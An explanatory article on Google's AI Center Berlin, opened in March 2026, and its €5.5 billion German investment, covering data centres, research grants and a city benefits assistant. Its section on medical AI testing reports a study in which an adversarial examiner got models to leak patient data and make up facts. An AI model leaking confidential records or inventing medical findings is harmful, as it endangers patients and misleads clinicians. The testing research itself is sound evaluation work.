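# Google's AI centre in Berlin and its €5.5 billion investment in Germany

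## What did Google open in Berlin, and what led up to it?

Google opened the Google AI Center Berlin on 5 March 2026, on converted floors of its office in central Berlin. The centre has room for research teams, product demonstrations and events. The company had already promised on 11 November 2025 to invest €5.5 billion in Germany from 2026 to 2029, most visibly in data centres in the state of Hesse.

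Google's AI centre in Berlin is connected to its €5.5 billion investment programme in Germany but is much smaller, though press coverage tends to conflate them. When Google (2025) announced the programme, it gave the Berlin office one sentence in a long list of projects, describing three additional floors with meeting rooms, a conference room and a demo space. The list did not include an AI centre, as the news agency AFP noted in *Google opens Berlin centre for 'AI development'*, a preview published by The Local on the morning of the opening. The €5.5 billion is therefore not the price of the centre, and the big construction work is some 400 kilometres away, near Frankfurt.

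### The opening day

Philipp Justus, who runs Google's business in Germany, said the centre was meant for "exchange" with academics, with policymakers and "ultimately also with companies" that apply AI. AFP quoted him in its report that day, which Courthouse News published as *Google opens AI center as Berlin defends US tech reliance*. In Google's own announcement, *We're opening the Google AI Center Berlin as a hub for researchers* (2026), the head of its research division, Yossi Matias, described a hub where people from Google's DeepMind, Research and Cloud units would meet leading figures from science, business and politics.

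The federal digital ministry had described a larger centre to AFP before the opening. In the preview carried by The Local, the ministry said it would combine cloud computing and data infrastructure, "AI development" operations and a space where start-ups and research centres could cooperate. The last two match what Google opened. The cloud and data infrastructure fits the data centres in Hesse much better than a few office floors in Berlin, and neither Justus nor Matias mentioned any computing infrastructure on the site.

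Three politicians came, including Kai Wegner, Berlin's governing mayor, who said the move "underscores Berlin's international significance as a science and technology hub". According to *Exchange and 3D video conferencing*, an article on the German technology news site heise, Wegner wants to make the city Europe's number one location for start-ups and regards Google as an important partner.

Helmholtz Munich's *Google Opens AI Center in Berlin and Supports AI Projects* reports that Dorothee Bär, the federal research minister, also attended and, like the other two, stressed the strategic importance of AI for Germany. Fabian Theis, a scientist at Helmholtz Munich, a health research institute, presented joint work with Google at the event. AFP and heise quoted the two men and not Bär, but in November 2025 she had called the €5.5 billion announcement "a powerful example" of the business partnerships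 that her High-Tech Agenda, the government's programme for key technologies, depends on.

Karsten Wildberger, the federal minister for digital transformation, said it was a good day for Germany as a location for AI, according to Berlinboxx's *Google eröffnet AI Center in Berlin* (2026). He also complained that AI regulation was "too complex", heise reported. He said safety should come first, but some problems only show up once people use a system, and regulators need new ways to react to them.

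Wildberger then addressed the awkwardness of a German minister celebrating an American company while his government calls for less dependence on American technology. Courthouse News, which has the fullest version of his remarks, reports that he considered digital sovereignty vital for the country and the continent, but didn't think it required "doing everything alone". Germany would go on working "in equal partnerships", he said, but also had to become much more active in developing things itself, in areas including IT infrastructure and cloud computing, both of which Google sells.

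In the AFP and heise reports, none of the politicians promised money or a change of policy along with their praise.

### The three Google units

Google DeepMind is the company's main AI laboratory. It began as a London start-up in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. It also developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. When the Berlin centre opened, Google's AI work was still led from London. Within half a year, in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Google had shifted the leadership to California under Koray Kavukcuoglu and that DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis had stepped back.

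Google Research, which Matias heads, is the broader research division, whose work ranges from basic computer science to medicine. Invest in Berlin's *Google AI Center Berlin* (2026), the city's promotional summary of Google's press release, says Google's AI research in the city began about ten years ago. It also says local researchers contributed to Gemini and to the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design on which today's language models are based. Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author of that paper, attended the opening.

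Google Cloud, the sales side, rents out computing power and software, including access to Gemini, to companies and public bodies. Its German customers include Mercedes-Benz, the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse and two university hospitals. The new data centres in Hesse are meant to serve this unit, making it the main link between the Berlin centre and the rest of the investment programme.

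### Servers, clouds and sovereignty

A data centre is a building full of servers, computers that store data and run software, including AI models, for users elsewhere. It needs cooling, a lot of electricity and a very fast internet connection. Google and many others build around Frankfurt partly because the city has DE-CIX, one of the world's largest internet exchange points, where separate networks exchange traffic.

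Cloud providers use such buildings to rent out computing power, storage and software over a network. A bank that moves to the cloud rents these instead of buying some of its own machines. The very large providers are called hyperscalers, a term that mostly refers to three American firms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Providers divide their cloud into geographic regions, and customers choose the region where their software will run. MIA's *Google makes 1bn-euro investment in German data centres, renewables* (2021), a report from the German news agency dpa, gives two reasons for having a region close by. Data travels faster over a short distance than across the Atlantic, and using data centres in the United States can cause legal and regulatory complications for European customers.

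Digital sovereignty, the hardest of these terms to define, here means the ability of a state, firm or citizen to choose, control and if necessary replace the digital technology they rely on. AFP explains it as keeping Europeans' data at home under local law and relying less on foreign suppliers. A Google data centre in Hesse can help store data in Germany, but it doesn't reduce reliance on a foreign supplier and may well increase it. In the AFP preview, Barbara Engels of the IW, a German economic research institute, described sovereignty as "strategic capacity for action" rather than self-sufficiency, and Wildberger's speech took a similar view. By that definition, a country can buy from Google as long as it can still act without it. Critics of such investments dispute whether Germany can.

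### Google in Germany before the centre

Google has been in Germany for more than twenty years. The steps that led to the centre are more recent:

- 2017: Google opened its first German cloud region, in Frankfurt, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google launches Berlin cloud region in Germany*.
- January 2019: Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, opened the present Berlin office at Tucholskystraße 2, on the river Spree.
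- 31 August 2021: Google pledged €1 billion for German data centres and renewable energy, with one site in Hanau, near Frankfurt, and another in the Berlin area.
- August 2023: the Berlin-Brandenburg cloud region went into service, Google's second in Germany and twelfth in Europe.
- 6 October 2023: Google inaugurated the Hanau data centre, the first of its own in the country, as its developer NDC-GARBE (2023) recorded.
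- 11 November 2025: Google announced the €5.5 billion investment programme, with a second Hessian data centre in the town of Dietzenbach.

The opening of Google's Berlin office in 2019 was already a political event. Justus attended, as did Bär, then minister of state for digitalisation, who replaced the Bavarian slogan "laptop and lederhosen" with one about dirndls and digitalisation. The building is a former telegraph office that once sent up to 20,000 telegrams a day through Berlin by pneumatic tube. Google said it had 300 staff there, on four floors covering 8,500 square metres. It listed the teams that moved in: cloud, marketing, Google Play, policy, sales, Google for Startups and YouTube. The list did not include a research team, although research was the main news seven years later and Google now dates its AI research in Berlin to before the 2019 opening. Either the researchers worked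 elsewhere or Google did not think them worth mentioning at the time.

Google's next pledge was €1 billion, in August 2021. At the press conference of November 2025, Justus described the new programme as "more than five times as much as in 2020", in the words of heise's *5.5 billion euros*, but he almost certainly meant 2021. The new €5.5 billion is five and a half times the earlier pledge, and Google's page on the Hanau site, *A data center built for the circular economy*, also dates the €1 billion to 2021.

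Google's record on that earlier promise is mixed, though it appears to have spent the money faster than planned. GTAI, the federal investment agency, described the promised spending in *Google Opens Its First Cloud Data Center in Germany* as part of a programme of more than €1 billion that would run until 2030. Yet by September 2025, Google (2025) had told the digital ministry in a submission that it had already invested over €1 billion in German digital infrastructure since 2021.

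Justus said in 2021 that the Hanau site would be fully operational in 2022, but the ribbon-cutting didn't take place until October 2023. The four-storey building has an area of 10,000 square metres, and its early customers included Lufthansa and Commerzbank.

The second site has progressed even more slowly. Google bought 30 hectares in Mittenwalde, south of Berlin, in 2022. Neuenhagen, east of the city, had been discussed earlier, but it lacked the water for cooling, according to local reports cited by DatacenterDynamics. The Berlin-Brandenburg cloud region opened in August 2023. *Google*, an article by the German telecoms company Telekom, which sells cloud services jointly with Google, gives the same date. But in November 2025 Justus told reporters that the region was "live" without a data centre of its own. Google presumably rents space in other operators' buildings around Berlin and sells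 the capacity under its own name, as cloud providers can. Its AI centre in Berlin and its own German data centres are therefore in different parts of the country.

### A government that wanted the money

Friedrich Merz's coalition, in office since May 2025, had inherited an economy that shrank in both 2023 and 2024. It was counting on AI to help revive growth and wanted much of the investment to come from private capital. Lars Klingbeil, the finance minister, appeared beside Justus at the press conference in November 2025 and called the plan an important signal for Germany as a business location. The programme involved no public money, which probably added to its appeal. Klingbeil wanted to mobilise "far more private investment", but he also said, as heise reported, "Individual success stories are not enough for us", and named structural reforms, cheaper energy and less bureaucracy as what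 would really matter. Katherina Reiche, the economy minister, took Google's decision as proof that Germany was a top location. Wildberger wanted the country in Europe's "top league" for data centres.

Also in November, however, Merz and the French president Emmanuel Macron backed the idea of favouring European firms to build up regional champions, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. AFP reported that strained relations with the United States under Donald Trump made people more uneasy about how much of the new investment in AI was American. *Why Google's data center plans spark concern in Germany* (Kaufmann, 2025) found both praise and caution within two days of Google's announcement. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital businesses, called Google's investments a "big win" but thought the government underestimated how much AI and data storage matter for sovereignty.

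The government has kept to both positions since the centre opened. Wildberger said in a speech presenting its data centre strategy in April 2026 that the point was digital sovereignty, not server halls (Bundesregierung, 2026). In October the government signed a declaration of intent on AI models for industry with Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market. *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin* (Daws, 2026) gives the venue as the Invest in Germany Summit.

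## Is the centre a research laboratory, a meeting place or a showroom?

The centre is mainly a meeting place. Google researchers have a floor there, and Google's Berlin group has worked on Gemini, but the group was in the city well before March 2026 and Google has announced no new research posts for the centre. The centre also has a showroom, and in much of its known programme since the opening, Google staff have taught start-ups and developers to use Google's own products.

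Descriptions of the centre depended a good deal on who gave them. The digital ministry spoke of "AI development" and cloud infrastructure, which made it sound like a technical facility. Berlinboxx went further and announced a new hub of global AI development, where teams from DeepMind, Google Research and Google Cloud would work together on applications. Matias wrote only that people from the three units would meet people from outside. Helmholtz Munich, whose scientists receive Google money for their projects, called the centre a platform for collaboration. The heise reporter who walked through it on the first day found converted parts of an office building. Google's account therefore agrees fairly well with those of the people who went there, while the ministry's differs from both.

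### The rooms

Invest in Berlin, summarising Google's press release, lists what is on the new floors:

- a floor for research
- a demo area for AI products
- a "TechTalk" space for up to 80 guests
- five event rooms, for around 200 events a year

Two hundred events a year would be about four a week, which five rooms could easily hold. Berlinboxx gives the figure as "up to 200", which is a much weaker promise because it only sets a maximum.

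In November 2025, Google promised three floors in former digital studios, with everything on this list except the research floor. It may have added that floor over the winter, or it may simply have left it out of a press release that was mostly about data centres. At some point in the next four months, Google also began to call this office extension an AI centre. The new name probably helped bring federal ministers to the opening.

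A TechTalk room is not unique to Berlin either. Google's Frankfurt office has one for up to 100 guests, and that office is not called an AI centre.

### Exhibits that left after the opening

Some of what visitors saw on 5 March was temporary. The main attraction was Google Beam, a 3D video conferencing system. Each of the two booths had a large screen with six cameras in its frame, and AI software combined their pictures into a 3D image on the other booth's screen. When the heise reporter gave the person on the screen a high-five, that person's hand turned blue. A booth costs €25,000, a conversation requires at least two booths, and no more than three people can take part.

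According to heise, a team had brought Beam from the United States just to present it and would soon take it down again, although Berlinboxx describes it as part of the centre's demo space. Some of the interactive stations were also temporary. On the day, the retailer Otto showed how a Gemini-based assistant in its app helps people choose what to buy. Düsseldorf's fire brigade showed how it had worked with Google to calculate locations and routes. There were also photo booths and puzzles about fake images.

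Google planned the demo space as a permanent part of the building. It has not made public what it has shown there since the opening.

### What outsiders can do there

On its German-language contact page for the centre, Google invites people to workshops in an "AI Academy", debates in an "AI Forum" and hackathons, where teams build software in a short time. It offers developers and start-up founders direct access to Gemini, Vertex AI (Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI applications) and Google AI Studio (a website for trying out Google's models). Anyone can already use all three over the internet, so the centre presumably adds help from people who know them well. Outsiders can also ask to hold their own AI events at the centre.

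All of this goes through a single email address. The page has no calendar or opening hours, and the centre doesn't seem to be open to walk-in visitors.

The AI Forum started on the opening day with a panel of scientists, who discussed more than Google's products. They agreed that AI would advance science, heise reported, but also that people would need new ways of dealing with the results. Alena Buyx of the Technical University of Munich compared AI to surgery. Doctors once had to cut every patient open. Now they can often use less invasive methods, but these sometimes fail, so every surgeon still has to know how to perform open surgery quickly.

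Google and its partners scheduled at least four more events in the building between March and June. The first, five days after the opening, was an invitation-only morning for the chief technology officers of start-ups. Its programme, Google Cloud's *CTO Connect with DeepMind*, included half an hour on Google's latest AI models and what they could do for a young company, a twenty-minute demonstration of AI Studio, and time to question staff from DeepMind and Google Cloud.

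On 17 March software developers came for a full day of talks and workshops in three parallel tracks. Google Cloud promised that they would build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and told them to bring laptops. Engineers from other companies gave some of the talks, but nearly all the sessions dealt with Google's tools. Google Cloud's *The Founder's Story Berlin*, scheduled for the afternoon of 29 April, has a similar mix: an overview of its services for start-ups, a DeepMind talk on Gemini, a venture capital investor's view of the market, a panel of founders, and drinks.

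These three events have an obvious commercial side, since a start-up that builds its product on Gemini usually keeps paying Google for as long as the product runs. Developers benefit from free training by the people who make the tools, but the training covers only one supplier's products.

It is also unclear whether the three events took place in the new rooms. Google Cloud gave the address as Tucholskystraße 2 and did not mention the AI centre. The office has had an auditorium since it opened in 2019, and it hosted similar events before the conversion. According to the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computer science institute in Potsdam, its students went there in 2024 to hear DeepMind staff and local teams talk about generative AI and browser security.

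The fourth event was definitely the centre's own, and it comes closest to the hub that Matias described. On 23 June the centre and LSE Generate, the entrepreneurship programme of the London School of Economics, held a one-day summit on responsible AI for founders, investors, academics, public officials and students. Two of the speakers were from DeepMind: Slav Petrov, a vice-president of research, and Nahema Marchal, who studies the ethics of AI. Others came from a venture capital firm, start-ups and TÜV AI Lab, which works on testing AI systems. LSE Generate's published schedule included sessions on trust in systems whose workings nobody can inspect, and on surveillance and free speech, which are awkward subjects for a company like Google.

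At 200 events a year, the centre would have held about sixty by the day of the summit. If it did, most were presumably small or closed meetings that nobody advertised, so the four known events may be a poor sample. Google also still holds some of its Berlin events elsewhere. Google Cloud's *AI Live + Labs Berlin*, a day of talks and exercises for managers and developers on 14 October, was at Karl-Marx-Straße 101, in another part of the city. An 80-seat room may have been too small for it.

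### What research Google does in Berlin

Justus told AFP at the opening that Google had "a whole range of outstanding researchers" working on AI in Berlin, Courthouse News reported. Earlier evidence supports this. In September 2024 Petrov gave a talk in Berlin about his AI lab there. AIDAQ's announcement of the talk, *Baby Steps and Giant Leaps*, lists large language models and Gemini among the things his teams were working on. So Google already had what was called an AI lab in Berlin a year and a half before the centre opened.

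According to his Google Research staff profile, *Slav Petrov*, Petrov is a co-lead on Gemini, has a doctorate from Berkeley and taught language processing at New York University for many years. That makes the city's claim to a part in Gemini credible. The size of that part is much harder to tell, because Gemini is a very large project with teams in several countries and Google does not break the work down by office.

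Berlin's claim to the Transformer is weaker. Google's *AI Timeline* lists the 2017 paper, "Attention Is All You Need", and describes the design as particularly well suited to understanding language. A Transformer compares each word in a passage with the others to determine which of them matter for its meaning, whereas earlier designs mostly read a text one word after another. Invest in Berlin credits "local researchers", and Uszkoreit, one of the paper's eight authors, is the obvious candidate. BIO's *Jakob Uszkoreit*, a speaker's biography from an American biotechnology association, lists a master's degree from Berlin's Technical University and work at Google on Google Translate, the Google Assistant and research at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI groups. The degree links him to the city, but it is unclear whether he was working there when he helped to write the paper, and one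 author's Berlin degree is not enough to credit the Transformer to Google's Berlin office.

Uszkoreit no longer works for Google either, although heise called him a Google researcher in its report on the opening. In 2021 he co-founded Inceptive, which uses AI to design medicines, and he is its chief executive. The company has its headquarters in Palo Alto, California, and a smaller office in Berlin. In June 2026 the American drug maker Alnylam announced a partnership with Inceptive worth up to $2 billion, including $30 million up front, and in September Alnylam still named him as Inceptive's chief executive. He therefore attended the opening as a distinguished former employee, and his presence is not evidence of what Google's researchers do in Berlin today.

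### Berlin's place within Google

Google moved the leadership of its AI work from London to California in the summer of 2026. It did not run that work from Berlin before the centre opened, and it does not now. In the move, Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's technology chief, took over daily management and reports directly to Pichai. He had spent 13 years at DeepMind and had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View during the previous year. Constantin reported that control of Gemini moved with him.

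Google says Hassabis wanted to get back to science, and he had apparently been handing over duties for about a year. Constantin treats this as one of two competing accounts. On either account, Berlin's researchers now work on a model whose leadership is nine time zones away.

Petrov's position is also unclear after the change. Constantin wrote in August that Kavukcuoglu was the only one of Gemini's co-leads still at Google, which conflicts with Petrov's staff profile. Petrov appeared at the Berlin summit in June as a vice-president of DeepMind. He may have left or changed jobs over the summer, or Constantin may have counted only the most senior leads. If he has left, Berlin has lost its best-known link to Gemini's leadership.

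London has lost the leadership, but it is getting a far bigger building than Berlin. Google's *Platform 37 and The AI Exchange* sets out the plans for a new block next to King's Cross station, designed by Bjarke Ingels and Heatherwick Studio. The name Platform 37 refers to the station and to move 37, a surprising move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind and other Google teams were to start moving in during the summer of 2026. The AI Exchange, a separate public space on the ground floor with exhibitions, cultural events and free courses, was to open later that year.

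In London, Google planned a workplace for its researchers with a separate public space, the AI Exchange, underneath. The Berlin centre looks more like the AI Exchange with a research floor attached. But while the AI Exchange is for anyone curious about AI, the Berlin centre is aimed mostly at developers, founders, scientists and officials, who have to register or write in first.

### What Google has not disclosed

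Google has not said what the Berlin conversion cost, and it gave no separate sum for Berlin when it announced the €5.5 billion programme. Nor has it said how many researchers work at the centre or whether it will hire more. The 2019 figure of 300 staff is for the whole Berlin office. Google had more than 2,500 employees at its four German sites in about 2024, according to the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which has a Google representative on its supervisory board.

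Google's announcement contains only one sentence about Berlin, but it describes a development centre in Munich with 30,000 square metres of office space for up to 2,000 staff. If Google had been planning a large new laboratory in Berlin, it would probably have given numbers for that as well.

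## Which research and public-service projects were announced with it?

Google presented two sets of projects at the opening. In Munich, Fabian Theis and the computer scientist Daniel Rückert are working on AI for medicine with money from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. In Berlin, the city's innovation lab, CityLAB, is developing an assistant to help old people claim basic income support, and plans to publish its results by the end of 2027. None of this work is based in the centre, and Google.org had picked the Munich researchers at least a month before the centre opened.

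### The partnership with Munich

Matias announced a "long-term research partnership" with the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Helmholtz Munich, building on their existing work together. He gave no sum, duration or list of topics. Heise reported that the two institutions presented DeepMind's AlphaFold that day.

Google and TUM have had a formal joint research agreement since 2018, with AI as a key subject. Google then became the first company from outside Europe to join the university's "Partners of Excellence", and TUM said Google would donate €1 million to the university's foundation, mainly for young researchers. Without published terms, it is hard to tell what the 2026 partnership adds.

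### Who gets the two million dollars?

Helmholtz Munich reported that Google.org's AI for Science fund had selected Theis's "Single Cell Foundation Models" and Rückert's "NextGen Health GenAI Benchmarks" as two of twelve initiatives worldwide. It wrote that they "receive a total of two million US dollars", which could be the sum for the two projects or for all twelve.

That amount can't be the total for all twelve recipients, who share $20 million, or about $1.7 million each on average, according to Google's *We’re announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund*. But Google lists only one project at TUM, and its description matches neither of the two that Helmholtz Munich named. The project is a model linking individual cells to whole organs. Doctors could use it to simulate the course of a disease and try out treatments on a computer. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML),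 to which both men belong, also described a single joint project in *Daniel Rückert and Fabian Theis Awarded Google.org AI for Science Grant*, published on 5 February 2026.

The two million dollars are therefore most likely the grant for this joint project, which would make it slightly larger than average. This is a guess, because Google has not published the individual amounts. eWeek's *Google Unleashes $20 Million Power Play to Revolutionize AI Research in Science* reported that the fund also came with $2 million in credits for Google's cloud, so someone may have confused these credits with a grant. The projects that Helmholtz Munich named could be parts of the joint one or have separate Google.org grants. Single-cell models would fit easily into a model of cells and organs, but benchmarks for medical chatbots would not.

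The fund is older than the investment programme. Google.org's head announced it in November 2024 (Johnson, 2024, *Google.org's $20 million fund for AI and science*). Google.org has since held a larger round worth $36 million. The 17 projects in *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge* include none from TUM or Helmholtz Munich, but one German institution, the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, is working with Eindhoven University of Technology on a nuclear fusion project on the list.

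### Theis's models of single cells

Almost every cell in a person's body contains the same genes, about 20,000 of them, but a nerve cell uses different ones from a liver cell. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it. Laboratories can separate a piece of tissue into its cells and count these copies in each one. These counts form the cell's gene-activity profile, a list of about 20,000 numbers, most of them zero. Older methods measured the average across a whole sample, which could hide a few cancer cells among thousands of healthy ones.

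Separating the cells destroys information about each cell's location and neighbours. A second technique, spatial transcriptomics, measures gene activity in thin slices of tissue and keeps the cells in place. Theis's group has built a model called Nicheformer that combines the two kinds of data. According to Helmholtz Munich, it can infer the likely surroundings of cells that have already been separated.

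Nicheformer is a foundation model, meaning that researchers first train it on a very large general collection of data and then adapt it to particular tasks. In a common form of this training, researchers hide some of the numbers in a cell's profile and train the model to predict them from the rest. If two genes are active, for instance, a third may nearly always be active too. Because the hidden numbers are known, nobody has to label the cells by hand. After training on millions of cells, the model has learned which genes tend to work together. It can then condense each profile into a much shorter list of numbers, and similar cells get similar lists. Researchers can then train it to recognise, say, a rare type of immune cell from relatively few examples.

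The main medical use of a good map of healthy cells is to compare a patient's cells with it, to find any that have begun to change and see which genes are involved. This might reveal a disease earlier or suggest a target for a drug. Berlinboxx mentions cancer diagnostics as a possible use. The more distant aim is a "virtual cell", a computer model that scientists could use to test a drug before trying it on real cells. The joint project with Rückert, much of whose work is on medical images, would extend this from cells to organs.

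All this is further off than the announcements suggest. In a preprint that Theis shared on Bluesky, his group wrote that large single-cell models "often underperform compared to simpler, domain-specific methods". To fix this, the group proposes training models to learn which pieces of data belong together instead of filling in missing numbers. This may work, but a hospital would want to see such a model beat the simpler methods before using it. Neither Google nor the Munich institutes have so far announced a finished model from the grant.

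### Rückert's tests for medical AI

Rückert's project is about generative AI, systems that write text or produce images. A hospital might use them to answer patients' questions or summarise their files. Helmholtz Munich names him as the project's leader, while the German Centre for Cardiovascular Research (DZHK) says in *Google supports Fabian Theis’ AI projects and opens an AI center* that he and Theis are developing the tests together.

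Developers often test such systems on medical exam questions. Leading models do very well on these, but that is weak evidence that they are safe to use. The questions are public, so a model may have seen them during training, and they are worded differently from the way real patients speak.

Rückert was one of the senior authors of a study in *Nature Health* in July 2026 that gives a good idea of what a stricter test would involve. His colleagues built an automated examiner called DAS, which holds a conversation with the medical AI and keeps changing the problem when it answers correctly. According to MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), the team tested four things:

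- Robustness: does the answer stay right when the patient adds something irrelevant? Someone with a skin rash might mention that their father recently had a heart attack.
- Privacy: does the system keep a patient's file confidential when someone asks for it with an apparently kind motive, such as helping the patient recover?
- Fairness: does the advice change with the patient's income or background, or because the patient sounds angry?
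- Invented facts: does the system make up findings or references when it doesn't know the answer?

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) got models to leak private information in 86% of scenarios and to change their recommendations in 81% of the fairness tests. On HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations, leading models failed more than 70% of the time, and widely used models invented facts at a rate of over 74%.

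Most of these are not error rates for ordinary use, because the examiner is designed to keep pushing until a model fails, and most patients don't do that. The figure for invented facts is more worrying because the team used no tricks to get it. They asked hard medical questions and checked the answers with a second automated system. Still, a paper published in July tested models from before then, and today's may do better, which is one reason the researchers want continuous testing.

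Besides these four tests, a hospital in Munich would have to check the system in German, on its own kinds of records, and with the doctors who would read the output. MCML's account of the study does not mention Google, so the study is evidence of what Rückert's group can do but not necessarily a result of the grant.

### CityLAB's assistant for basic income support

Basic income support in old age (*Grundsicherung im Alter*) is a German benefit for people past retirement age whose pension and savings don't cover their living costs. It is means-tested, so applicants have to document their income, assets and expenses. According to CityLAB Berlin's March newsletter (2026), the procedure is so long that only a fraction of those entitled ever apply.

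CityLAB is the city's public innovation laboratory. The non-profit Technologiestiftung Berlin runs it, and the governing mayor's office funds it. Its director, Benjamin Seibel, called the new "Beyond Forms" project "truly visionary" in a press release on the day the centre opened (CityLAB Berlin, 2026). Google.org is contributing $1 million to the project. It also sent a team of Google employees to work on it for six months, which Invest in Berlin calls Germany's first Google.org Fellowship. The other partner is the Senate department for social affairs, which is a city ministry.

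CityLAB refers more broadly to "vulnerable" groups and their access to public services. Berlinboxx and Invest in Berlin's summary of Google's press release both name the benefit as support in old age. The two accounts are consistent, since CityLAB had also worked with the same department on the application form for that benefit.

Online application forms usually show the same boxes as the paper version, and applicants have to work out which ones apply. CityLAB wants an AI agent to do this for them. The agent would ask about the applicant's life in plain language, perhaps by voice, read documents such as a pension statement from a photo, and put the answers into the right boxes. It could also point out other benefits the applicant might be able to claim. Officials would receive fewer incomplete applications and spend less time requesting missing documents.

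CityLAB has not described the technology in detail, but a similar federal project shows how it could work. Stefan Ziller, a Green member of Berlin's parliament, asked the city government about the planned "Deutschland-App", a single app for public services. According to the government's answer, published in *Deutschland-App und ihr Anschluss an die Berliner Verwaltung* (Ziller, 2026), the AI first works out what each field of a form means. The assistant then asks only for the information relevant to the applicant's situation, in a chat, by voice or in a simplified form. A widow who rents her flat would presumably not have to read the questions for homeowners. That app, too, was still a prototype in July 2026.

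The Berlin assistant is not available yet. According to CityLAB Berlin's *Beyond Forms*, the team identified possible uses at the end of 2025, planned to have a prototype by mid-2026, and will document the results and publish them as open source by the end of 2027. Other cities could then use and adapt the code for free. CityLAB does not appear to have announced the prototype, though it may be testing it with a few applicants. The lab has already launched BärGPT, an AI assistant for Berlin's civil servants, which had more than 13,000 users after two months.

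A wrong answer matters more here than in an office assistant, since an old person could lose money or have to pay it back. In *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*, an article on the federal digital ministry's plans, Menhard (2026) objected that AI agents are opaque and make too many mistakes. She also argued that they distract from the underlying problem that German authorities keep their knowledge in documents instead of machine-readable data. Her objection partly applies to Berlin, because an agent that helps someone through a badly designed form doesn't fix the form. However, CityLAB has also tried to improve the form itself. It says it will protect applicants' data on a "sovereign" cloud, but doesn't name the provider.

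One safeguard is to have a person check each application. Google.org gave $1.5 million to a comparable project in California. There, Nava (2025), which builds digital services for public authorities, is developing agents that fill in benefit applications while caseworkers oversee them. CityLAB has not said who would check the applications in Berlin.

### The October offer to European researchers

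On 14 October 2026, at an AI summit in Dublin, Google offered scientific AI tools to 200 European researchers. The European Commission will choose the researchers from those it supports through RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science, according to trend.at's *Google stellt seine KI europäischen Forschern zur Verfügung* (2026). The tools include the weather model WeatherNext, AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA. The researchers will also share $3 million in credits for Google's cloud, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026).

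Neither outlet connects the offer with Berlin. German scientists may well be among the 200, but there is no reason to count the offer as one of the centre's projects.

### Does Google's money shape the research?

Critics of company-funded research worry mainly about the choice of questions, and about researchers who keep quiet because they hope for another grant. Few claim that the companies dictate results. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) compared the technology industry's spending on universities with that of the tobacco industry. They found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. This shows that such funding is common, but not that it changed anyone's findings.

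Google.org's grants influence what scientists work on, even if nobody at Google interferes. The AI for Science fund pays only for research that uses AI, so a laboratory with a good idea about malaria that doesn't involve AI cannot get this money. Two of the fund's twelve recipients plan to work with versions of AlphaFold. Cloud credits add to this influence, because researchers can spend them only at Google and their data and software end up there.

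Google has a more direct say in contract research. At TUM it funded seven projects on AI and cybersecurity, including seven doctoral posts. According to TUM, professors lead the projects and Google's experts advise them. One project studies attitudes to AI-assisted content moderation and "promoting acceptance" of it, which suits Google as the owner of YouTube. Other topics suit the company less, such as the data protection risks of general-purpose AI in Europe and how attackers can make language models reveal private data. TUM had more freedom with an earlier Google donation, which came without conditions and which it used for a cybersecurity network launched in February 2023.

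The conflict of interest is clearest where researchers study the donor's own business. *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) announced another $15 million in April 2026 for think tanks and academic institutions working on the future of AI. Rückert's benchmarks raise the same problem. If they are good, hospitals will use them to decide which systems to buy, and Google presumably wants to sell systems to hospitals. Publishing the test methods and the results for every model, including Google's, would be a reasonable protection.

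Supporters of these partnerships reply that the scientists keep their independence and get computing power and expertise that universities lack. Universities do lack these resources. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's AI models in 2021 were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. But the October offer will do little to close that gap. It divides $3 million among 200 people, or $15,000 each, which is enough to run existing models on a research problem but far too little to train a new one of that size. Access to the models is probably worth more than the money.

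The case for independence is stronger in Munich. Both groups have published findings that are awkward for the makers of large AI models, although much of that work probably predates the grant. Theis also has other sponsors. The Helmholtz Association, which is mostly publicly funded, supports his centre's work on a virtual cell through one of its programmes. The programme's first four projects shared €11 million over three years, Helmholtz Munich reported, which is more per project than Google.org's average grant. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which belongs to Meta's founder and his wife, joined two other foundations in giving Theis $400,000 for open-source research software, according to Helmholtz Munich's *Funding Boosts Expansion of Key Biomedical Tools*.

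CityLAB is in a weaker position because Google.org is the only outside funder it names for Beyond Forms, and Google employees helped with the technical work in the first six months, when a team makes many of the choices that are hard to reverse later. Publishing the code as open source would let other programmers see those choices and replace any Google technology the assistant depends on.

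## What does the €5.5 billion pay for, and how far has it been built?

Most of the money probably goes into data centres in Dietzenbach and Hanau, two towns near Frankfurt. Google has not published how it divides the €5.5 billion, so the Berlin centre's share is unknown. In October 2026 Google still listed the Dietzenbach data centre as in development, and it wants the first part to start running in 2027. It broke ground on the Hanau extension in April 2026.

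### The items on Google's list

When Google announced the programme in November 2025, it named these projects:

- Dietzenbach: a new data centre, which is also meant to heat homes
- Hanau: further investment in the data centre that opened in 2023
- Munich: the conversion of the Arnulfpost, a historic building, into the development centre for up to 2,000 staff
- Frankfurt: another office floor, the 24th of a tower in the city
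- Berlin: the three floors that became the AI centre
- Electricity: a contract with the energy company Engie, now extended to 2030, and power from an offshore wind farm run by Ørsted
- Training and nature: digital skills projects with two foundations and a vocational school in Hanau, and the protection of a wetland in Hesse

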